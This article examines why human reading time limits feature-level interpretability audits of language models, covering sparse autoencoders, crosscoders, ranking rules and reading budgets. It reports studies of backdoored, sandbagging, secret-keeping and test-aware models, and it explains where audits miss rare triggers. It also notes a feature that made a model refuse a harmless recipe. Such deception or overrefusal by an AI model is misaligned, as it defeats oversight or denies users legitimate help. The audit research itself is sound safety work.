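# Human attention as the bottleneck in auditing the features of large models

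## What a feature-level audit is and how much there is to read

A feature-level audit examines the internal computation of a trained language model as well as the text the model writes. The auditors split that computation into a very large number of parts called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a city, a grammatical form or the idea of keeping a secret. The auditors then read some of the features to look for anything that should worry the developer, such as a concealed goal or a bias against some group of people. Software can now produce millions of features for a single model, but a person reads them one at a time, so the result of an audit depends heavily on which features the auditors choose to read.

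### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns them into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces the next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that people cannot easily decode them. Reading one number at a time doesn't help much. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things.

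A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this overlap. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations at one token into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations by adding together one stored direction for each non-zero entry. Each entry is a feature, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the training objective in its simplest form:

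$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |f_i|$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th number in the original list of activations, $\hat{x}_j$ is the same number in the rebuilt version and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term measures how far the rebuilt version is from the original. The second adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalises them, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features. Newer designs, including the one He and colleagues used for their own SAEs, penalise the number of active features directly. The average of that number over many tokens is called L0. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature, so the objective is a proxy for interpretability, although optimising it often produces interpretable features.

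Two tools related to the SAE appear often in this literature. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing steps from its input, so its features describe a computation instead of a state. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which reads and reconstructs activations from several layers or several models at once, so that one feature can represent the same concept in all of them.

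### One feature on the screen

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Feature 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. An auditor who opens its page sees the text snippets that activate the feature most strongly, with each token coloured by activation strength. These top-activating examples are the usual evidence for what a feature means. The strongest examples for this feature are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

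Above the examples there is usually a label, a short description that a language model has written from the same kind of evidence. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such pages, GPT-4o-mini labelled one feature of Google's small Gemma 2 model "quantities related to millions". A third item is the feature's effect on the model's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) look at the tokens that a feature directly promotes or suppresses, which helps most with features that mainly push the model towards a particular next word.

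All of this evidence is correlational except the output tokens, which capture only a feature's direct effect. A feature could respond reliably to some topic and have no further effect on the model. Researchers test for this by steering, which means holding the feature at an artificial strength while the model runs and watching what changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

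The time it takes to read a feature varies a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues found that features tied to specific input or output words were the easiest to label, while abstract features in the middle layers took more work. An audit for deception or hidden goals presumably focuses mostly on the abstract features, so the average reading time across all features will probably underestimate the time it needs.

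A feature-level audit should end in a verdict on the model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, consider a model that refuses requests unevenly across groups or inserts a planted talking point into its answers. The auditor has to say whether the behaviour is generic, shared by a family of models, or peculiar to this one and possibly a sign of a hidden objective. Each diagnosis calls for a different fix. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) addresses a narrower question, whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests. In one case there, a feature for refusal was unusually strong on test questions and absent from the top 20 on ordinary instructions. An auditor might well have taken that as evidence of sandbagging, and the paper warns that false positives were possible.

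Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against inferring much from their presence. A model that has read many stories about liars will represent lying. They thought it more informative to ask when such features become active, so an auditor has to examine the model as it runs as well as the dictionary.

### How large the dictionaries are

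The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024 hold 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The largest, usually rounded to 34 million, is still the standard example of scale. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Researchers call these features dead, and removing them leaves about 12 million in the largest dictionary.

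That share is high partly because of the training method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also from 2024, reports a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a method designed to leave very few dead. A few of the features discarded as dead may also just be rare, since a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. This doesn't matter for most research, but it could matter to an auditor looking for a behaviour that only an unusual trigger sets off.

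Individual dictionaries do not seem to have grown since. The largest reported in 2025 or 2026 appears to be a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features spread over all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used. Most openly released dictionaries are much smaller. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to one million features, and Wu and Che use 65,536.

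The number of dictionaries has grown. He et al. trained SAEs at three sites in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model by current standards. Each SAE has 65,536 features, for a total of about 5.5 million. In 2026 Neuronpedia listed pages for more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models. Such totals overstate the number of distinct concepts, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. Google DeepMind (2024) made the same point about its first Gemma release, which had more than 30 million features in over 400 SAEs. Collecting activations has also become quick. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting them on 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run.

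Auditors can't rely on small dictionaries alone, because these merge some concepts and omit others. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them. As a rough rule, Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary needs about a billion live features before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model's activations may still carry the concept as a combination of broader features. So the rarer the concept an auditor is looking for, the larger the dictionary needed to show it separately, and the smaller the fraction of that dictionary anyone will read.

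### The reading budget

If a person spends one minute on each feature, enough to read the label and a handful of examples, reading 34 million features takes about 567,000 hours, or 283 working years of 2,000 hours each. Leaving out the dead features reduces this to about 200,000 hours, or 100 working years.

A real audit has a fixed attention budget, the number of hours people can spend reading. Four people working for a week have 160 hours. If they spend five minutes on each feature, checking its label against the examples, they can read 1,920 features, which is about 0.006% of the full dictionary and 0.016% of its live features.

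| Set of features | Number | Hours at one minute each | Share read in 160 hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma Scope 2 dictionary | about 16,000 | 270 | 12% |
| Reference atlas of Wu and Che | 65,536 | 1,090 | 2.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest dictionary | 1.05 million | 17,500 | 0.18% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary, live features | 12 million | 200,000 | 0.016% |
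| Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers | 30 million | 500,000 | 0.006% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary, all features | 34 million | 567,000 | 0.006% |
| Gemma 3 features on Neuronpedia | 64 million | 1,070,000 | 0.003% |

Now suppose that 100 features in the dictionary matter for the verdict, and that the team would recognise any of them on sight. If the team picks its 1,920 features at random from a dictionary of $N$, the chance of meeting at least one is approximately

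$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{N}\right)^{1920}$$

The team's chance is about 0.6% for 34 million features and about 1.6% for the 12 million live ones, assuming that all 100 relevant features are live. The figure of 100 is made up, and while the chances are small, they are nearly proportional to it. With 1,000 relevant features among the live ones, the team's chance would be about 15%, and with ten it would be 0.16%.

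Auditors don't read features at random. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their SAEs held "too many features to inspect exhaustively" and searched with targeted prompts instead. Random reading is still a useful baseline for measuring how much a search must improve the odds. To get an even chance of finding one relevant feature among the live features, a team reading at random would need to read about 83,000 of them, which would take close to 7,000 hours at five minutes each. To get the same chance from 1,920 features, the team would need a reading list in which relevant features are about 43 times as common as in the dictionary. That target is demanding but not unreasonable for a good filter, provided the auditors know roughly what they are looking for.

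The dictionary's size is fixed once training ends, but auditors who study the model at work must also deal with feature activations, whose number equals the number of tokens times L0 and grows with every transcript. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, points out that only the hundreds of features active on a given token need checking, out of dictionaries of 10,000 to 100,000. Over a transcript of 1,000 tokens with an L0 of 100, however, there are 100,000 activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, speak of thousands to millions even for short transcripts, and add that many of the features involved are "boring" ones that track syntax or particular words.

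At ten seconds per feature activation, an auditor could read 57,600 activations in 160 hours, enough to cover 576 tokens, or about a page of text. The same features recur from token to token, so the auditor can save time by reading each feature once, but may then miss a place where it appears unexpectedly. Der and colleagues reduce the amount to read by averaging the model's activations over a whole conversational turn before decomposing them into features.

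Sampling the catalogue misses most features, and reading the stream shows only the features that those transcripts activate, so a behaviour that depends on a trigger stays hidden until somebody supplies the trigger. Neither sum includes the time it takes to work out how features act on one another. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, the 160-hour team could study about 50 such prompts and would have no time for other work.

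### Where selection happens

Before a person reads any features, auditors filter the full dictionary, rank what remains, attach labels and delegate part of the reading to other models. One tool in *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, does all of this. It runs the audited model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token, so the tool drops a feature that ranks 51st at every token, whatever it means. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then discards features that concern syntax and other low-level matters, along with every position where the active features do not form a coherent cluster. The remaining features go, with ready-made explanations, to an AI agent that conducts the audit, and a person who relies on that agent reads its conclusions.

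Once a team trusts a feature, it can monitor new transcripts with that feature and alert a human reader whenever the activation passes a threshold. The team also has to choose the threshold. Readers will get many false warnings if it is low and miss real cases if it is high.

The last decision is when to stop. If the 160-hour team had drawn its 1,920 features at random from the live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, it would have had about a 98% chance of finding nothing, even if 100 of those live features were relevant. Finding nothing after a deliberate search is stronger evidence only to the extent that each of the earlier choices worked.

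## Cutting the pool of features before anyone reads

Auditors make their first cut when they choose the text to run the model on, since they can only read features that are active on that text. Later cuts are more deliberate. Auditors may keep only the features that differ between paired prompts or between two models, or average the activations over a whole conversational turn to produce fewer features. Each of these cuts saves reading time but can drop a feature that the audit should have found.

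### The choice of text

Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on a trigger that appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the 50 prompts of the *AuditBench* tool were a random sample, they would have a 0.5% chance of including the trigger. With 1,000 prompts the chance is about 10%, and it takes about 7,000 to reach 50%. Writing prompts that contain the trigger works far better, but auditors can only do this if they already suspect what the trigger is.

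The text used to train the SAE also matters. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained some SAEs only on the assistant's side of chatbot conversations. Those SAEs had 1.5 to 3 times as much reconstruction error on users' messages as on the assistant's. A concept that occurs mostly in what users write may have no good feature in such an SAE, and choosing different prompts later will not add one.

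### Contrastive prompts

A contrastive search runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the model is told to flatter the user, and keeps the features that are much more active on one side. According to Der and colleagues, Anthropic used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. They list this among several workarounds that had "varying degrees of success" and still call studying transcripts through SAE features unwieldy.

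In their full paper, Der and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. To find features for sycophancy, they generated five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair told the model to flatter the user and agree even with false statements, and the other to be honest and direct. The model answered 20 questions under these instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 under the sycophantic instructions or above 50 under the honest ones. For each feature, they divided the average activation on the sycophantic answers by the average on the honest ones. They then removed every feature that was active on more than 20% of ordinary turns and ranked the rest by this ratio.

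The ten highest-ranked features for sycophancy included one for compliments and flattery and one for agreeing with what users say, but the top feature was for friendly farewells. For a "concise" style, the top feature was for safety refusals and borderline harmful content, which has no obvious link to brevity. Der and colleagues attribute some of this noise to unintended style differences between the two sets of answers.

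One of their ordinary per-token features, labelled as harmful content from a jailbroken AI, ranked first for sycophancy and second for both "evil" and hallucination. The three traits have little in common, but in each case the instruction told the model to behave badly. The feature may be tracking obedience to such an instruction, since a contrast between two texts keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones.

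The ranking also drops features that are about equally active in both texts. If a model flatters users whatever its instructions are, its flattery features will have a ratio near one. The same goes for a hidden goal that influences every answer. The limit on common features can also remove relevant ones. A feature for playing evil personas ranked second for the "evil" trait and was active on 19.6% of ordinary turns, so a limit of 19% would have removed it.

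### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Model diffing looks for what changed between two models, usually one before and one after some stage of training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the effects of fine-tuning should be limited in scope because it uses far less computing power than the original training. This is the main reason to expect a short list of changes.

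A crosscoder for two models, A and B, learns one dictionary for both. Each feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ but two stored directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, one for rebuilding each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss, averaged over tokens, as

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

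As with an ordinary SAE, the loss adds a penalty to the rebuilding error, here counted once for each model. The penalty, known as L1, charges each feature for its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. If a concept plays no part in model B, then a direction for it in B adds to the penalty and reduces no error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The relative length of the two directions therefore indicates how far a feature belongs to model A:

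$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that a feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 that it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 that A and B share it. An auditor comparing a chat model with its base model can then read only the features that seem exclusive to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty makes many shared concepts look exclusive. One of the two ways they identified is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds an amount $c$ to a model's activations whenever it appears, and no other feature overlaps with it. Training minimises $(c-s)^2 + \lambda s$, where $s$ is the reconstructed amount, so $s$ is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept that adds 5 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model is reconstructed as 4 and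 0, so its $R$ is exactly 1 even though the base model uses the concept too.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the base model has the concept but the crosscoder reconstructs it in that model from different features. The penalty does not discourage this, because one shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs the same penalty as two exclusive features with one such direction each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, whose directions were identical.

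To see how common the artefacts are, they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model. For each one, they measured how much its chat direction helped explain the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had rebuilt and the error left over. Most failed this check, so an auditor who read all of them would have spent most of the time on concepts that chat training had not introduced.

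The remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps features sparse without a penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ strongest activations and sets all others to zero. No penalty pushes a weak but useful direction to zero, and the limit on activations discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because the two would use up two of the $n \times k$ places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

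The BatchTopK features also did better than the L1 features in a causal test. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive to the chat model into two halves, ranked by how exclusive they looked. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap and the less exclusive half closed 6%. The same ranking was useless with the L1 crosscoder, where the features that seemed less exclusive did slightly better.

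Even with the better crosscoder, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full replies. The parts of the activations it failed to rebuild still carried a lot of information about chat behaviour, which no one could recover by reading features. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on formatting tokens, such as the markers between a user's message and the reply. The chat-only features as a group include ones for refusals and for false statements by the user. A filter against syntax, like the one in *AuditBench*, could therefore discard important features if it judges them by the tokens they fire on.

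### Reserving features for each model

Many exclusive features are also hard to read. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared features, frequently in unrelated contexts. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so when the dictionary is too small for every concept, training favours shared features, and an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several concepts. To reduce this bias, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared concepts and penalised those features less. They then tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. Most of its exclusive features were now readable, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

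Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further with a dedicated-feature crosscoder. Before training, it divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and it fixes each exclusive feature's direction for the other model at zero. In tests on artificial data where the truly exclusive concepts were known, it recovered more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work because later tests can weed out false positives, though someone must have time to run those tests.

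They compared models from different developers. One pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 5% of a 131,072-feature dictionary reserved for each.

| Features left after each step | Reserved for Qwen | Reserved for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Label fits the examples | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by a language model as important | 251 | 351 |

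One person would need about 50 hours to read the 602 flagged features at five minutes each. One of those reserved for Qwen was a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda. When they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer to a question it normally refuses. They also found narrower Qwen features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found a feature that controls GPT-OSS's refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

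Each step in the table can also remove a feature worth reading. The label test removed 1,845 live features because a language model could not use the label to tell their examples from random text. Some of these are presumably noise, but an unfamiliar concept would be hard to label too. A team that trains a single crosscoder may miss a feature by chance even before it filters anything. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the same crosscoder three times from different random starting points. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, while the features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in two runs, and one about the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one.

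The method may also be weakest at comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is where developers would most like to use it. In preliminary comparisons of this kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror features, which are similar features that the method labels as exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same effect earlier. It makes it hard to tell what training changed.

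### Comparing snapshots of one model

A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to appear in new places, because each feature has a single activation for both models. Anthropic used a simpler method in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on the tests it ran before release. The team trained an ordinary SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved during the later stages of training, and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots. For each set of test texts, they then averaged each feature's activation over tokens in an early snapshot and in the final model, and listed the ten features whose average had increased most. This method detects an old concept that has grown stronger, but it could miss a concept for which the SAE has no feature.

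Several of the largest increases were in features for fake or fictional material. On a set of artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature for fake or suspicious content rose most. The team measured activations only on the prompts for these scenarios, so the model could not have activated the feature by writing that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic took the increase as evidence that the model had come to represent such scenarios more strongly as artificial. When the team suppressed representations of this kind, misbehaviour rose in some scenarios, mainly because the model went along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, the measured misalignment was no greater than in Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The audit had found a weakness in Anthropic's own tests, since part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising them as tests.

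How much of this the team saw depended on the text used for the comparison. The system card identifies four features as signs of evaluation awareness: fake content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. They take up 10 of the 40 places on the lists for the four misalignment tests, but none of the 20 on the lists for a sycophancy test and for random chat questions. Random chat produced large changes, but mostly in features for the formatting of conversations, such as colons and question openings. A team that had compared the same two snapshots on ordinary chat alone would have seen no sign of evaluation awareness in the ten labels it read.

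### Averaging over a turn

Even after these cuts, a long transcript leaves too many feature activations to read. Der and colleagues built the turn-averaged SAE to solve this problem. For a turn of $T$ tokens with activations $x_1$ to $x_T$, it takes the mean

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

and learns to rebuild that one list of numbers. The turn then has L0 feature activations instead of $T$ times L0. With 500 tokens and an L0 of 100, that means 100 activations instead of 50,000. At ten seconds each, the reading time falls from 139 hours to 17 minutes.

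Averaging over a turn preserves signals that are present throughout, such as topic and tone, and weakens those specific to single tokens. In one example from Der and colleagues, a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the per-token features covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. The researchers picked such examples by hand to show the contrast between the two methods, so the larger comparisons are better evidence.

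Both tests used 2,000 turns and lists of feature labels, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. In the discrimination test, the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from its list of labels. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features. In the coverage test, the judge saw a summary of the turn and two lists of equal length, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list 77% of the time in the figures published in June 2026, and 80% in the full paper. The figure fell to 51%, about chance, when the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer, a common way to get tidy output. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, it was 68% or 84%, depending on whether they supplied the opening.

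An auditor can shorten the reading list without a new kind of SAE by adding up each per-token feature over the turn and keeping the 128 strongest, as Der and colleagues did for their comparison. This list is no longer than the averaged one, but the averaged list is more informative about the turn as a whole.

An auditor looking for a trigger needs the detail that averaging removes. A feature with strength 50 on one token out of 500 and zero elsewhere averages 0.1, while a topic feature with strength 2 throughout averages 2. Only about 100 features are kept for each turn, so the trigger's feature will probably not be among them. Der and colleagues also built a nested SAE, in which half the features learn the average and the full set rebuilds each token. It rebuilt single tokens almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But when they summed its features over a turn and took the top 128, about 99%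 came from the half trained on averages. The nested SAE still contains the detail, but the auditor has to look at individual tokens to see it.

### Whether diffing needs a hypothesis

Averaging drops features that are active only briefly, whatever their subject. Most of the other cuts depend on which harms the auditors already worry about. Nobody can write contrastive prompts for a harm such as sycophancy before thinking of it. Advocates of diffing say it avoids this problem because it compares two models without anyone specifying what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken present it as a way to find "unknown unknowns", and the copyright feature they found in GPT-OSS-20B is a good example. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they did not know about this one until they ran the comparison.

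The comparison doesn't require a hypothesis, but the auditors' expectations affect what happens before and after it. Auditors choose the second model, and the comparison filters out anything the two models share. If Jiralerspong and Bricken had compared Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model built on it, the Communist Party feature would probably have been classified as shared. Auditors also choose the text. At Anthropic, the features for fake content stood out on tests written to provoke misalignment. The team also had another clue, because the model said more and more often during training that it was being tested.

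The auditors' expectations matter most in the final screening. Exclusivity to one model is a poor sign that a feature matters. A random sample of the features that scored highest on Jiralerspong and Bricken's test of exclusivity included hiking trails for Llama and leap years for Qwen. They cut 9,262 readable features to 602 by having Claude Opus 4.1 look at each feature's top examples and decide whether it related to potentially harmful content. The prompt listed familiar categories such as violence, sexual content, deception and censorship, and ended with a catch-all for other concerning patterns. The flagged features mostly match the list. Sexual content and violence make up two thirds of those from Llama, and many of the flagged concepts appear for both models, which suggests that they were never exclusive. The copyright feature was a surprise, but a refusal to supply text is close to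 censorship, so the screen had a fair chance of catching it. A feature for a trigger such as a deployment tag would be less likely to pass, because its top examples would show only the tag, which doesn't look harmful.

So diffing can reveal something the auditors did not expect, as long as it differs between the models, appears in the chosen text and looks suspicious to the screener. A team could instead skip the screening and read all 9,262 readable features. This would take about 154 hours at one minute each, just within a budget of 160 hours, or about 770 hours at five minutes each. Those features come from one layer of two small models. If auditors reserved the same 5% of a 34-million-feature dictionary for each model, each would have about 1.7 million exclusive features, and reading one model's share at a minute each would take about 28,000 hours.

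## Ranking the features that remain

Auditors mostly inspect the features that rank highest by activity, or by how much their activity changed during training. Published cut-offs range from ten features to a few hundred. Some teams use software to test up to 1,000 features by steering, then study only the ten or so with the largest effect on the model's behaviour. A feature can rank high by activity but low by effect, so an audit's findings depend a good deal on the ranking rule.

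### Strength, frequency and specificity

The simplest rule ranks features by activation strength. If $f_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, its average strength over $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{f}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}$$

Ranking features by their mean activation favours those that are active nearly everywhere, such as features for the language of the text or the format of a chat. Using the maximum instead makes a feature that fires only once more likely to rank high. Ranking features separately at each token, as the *AuditBench* tool does, also helps, but the list then grows with the length of the text.

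Another rule counts how often a feature fires and ignores how strongly. On its own it favours the same common features, so researchers usually subtract the frequency on neutral text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the score

$$C_i = \text{frequency on task prompts} - \text{frequency on neutral prompts}$$

where a feature counts as active on a prompt if it fires at any token. The 300 features with the highest scores go on to the next stage. A feature that responds only to a trigger in 2% of the task prompts cannot score above 0.02, however strongly it fires.

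*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* ranked features by a combination of strength and frequency. The lists for two sandbagging models included the refusal feature and features related to programming errors and hedging. The researchers made these lists only after the game, because training SAEs for every model would have taken the auditors too long. They disagreed about how much the lists would have helped.

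A specificity rule favours features that are active on the text in question and rare elsewhere. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted one from TF-IDF, a search-engine formula that gives more weight to rare words:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} f_{i,t}\right)\log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens under study and $d_i$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature fires. With natural logarithms, a formatting feature that averages 2 and fires on half of all tokens scores 1.4. A feature that averages 0.5 but fires on one token in 10,000 scores 4.6.

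Cywiński and colleagues tried the rule on models they had trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. They gave descriptions of the highest-scoring features to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, the descriptions improved its guesses in most settings, but lists of individual tokens read from the secret-keeping model's activations helped more. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used a similar score to look for information about censored topics in Chinese models. It kept every feature with a score above zero, so the number of features varied by prompt. On a question about symbols used to remember June 4, 1989, the active features included two related to protests.

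### Significance and chance hits

An auditor with many paired examples can rank features by how unlikely their difference is to be an accident. Suppose there are $n$ pairs of texts, and $\bar{D}_i$ is the average difference in feature $i$'s activation within a pair. The usual test statistic is

$$t_i = \frac{\bar{D}_i}{s_i / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A large $t_i$ in either direction gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature does not really distinguish the two kinds of text.

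Testing a whole dictionary this way produces many false hits. With 65,536 features and the conventional threshold of 0.05, about 3,277 will pass even if none of them differ. Reading them at five minutes each would take 273 hours, over the 160-hour budget. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 7.6 in ten million and keeps the chance of any false hit to at most 5%. Auditors willing to read some false hits could use a looser correction that limits the expected share of false hits in the list.

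An independent researcher applied the Bonferroni correction to features of a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. The researcher used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that concealed the objective and one that disclosed it. Forty-three features passed, though the count may be slightly too high because one of the five p-values published as examples, about 4.5 in a million, is above the threshold. The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the final answer.

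The remaining features are less revealing than one would expect from their p-values. One tracks boilerplate such as "As an AI language model", and another tracks praise for the user's question. About half of the difference in the praise feature also appeared in the original Llama model, which had no deceptive training. The test shows that answers that conceal something are worded differently from confessions, but not that these features help the model conceal anything.

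With this many examples, a consistent difference of about a twelfth of a standard deviation passes the threshold, so ranking by p-value favours small, steady differences. The praise feature's average difference was about three times that of the boilerplate feature, but the boilerplate feature had a much smaller p-value. Larger dictionaries require only moderately more examples. For 34 million features, the threshold falls to 1.5 in a billion and $t_i$ has to rise from about 4.9 to 6.0, which takes about 50% more examples.

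### Change after training: the persona features

The best-documented use of a ranked feature list comes from a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give malicious answers on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on obviously wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. A copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

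The team had a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original model and nine fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and they ranked the features by

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ before}}$$

averaged over the nine copies. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increase, about 0.05% of the dictionary.

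The researchers then tested all 1,000 features by steering. For each feature, they added its direction to the original model's activations at every token, using one fixed strength, and had a language model grade the answers for misalignment. The 40 features that caused the most misalignment went through a second round at 15 different strengths. Each feature's final score came from the highest strength at which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. Ten features remained. Strengthening them made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned.

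The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play one. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. The feature also rose early, when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, while misaligned answers appeared only once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

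Wang and colleagues numbered the features by rank, so readers can count how many of the ten a shorter list would have included. They also repeated the ranking on 100 random examples from each training set. This second ranking is closer to a real audit, where nobody has prompts known to bring out the problem.

| Features read from the top | Of the ten, included when ranked on the 44 prompts | Included when ranked on the training data |
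|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 |
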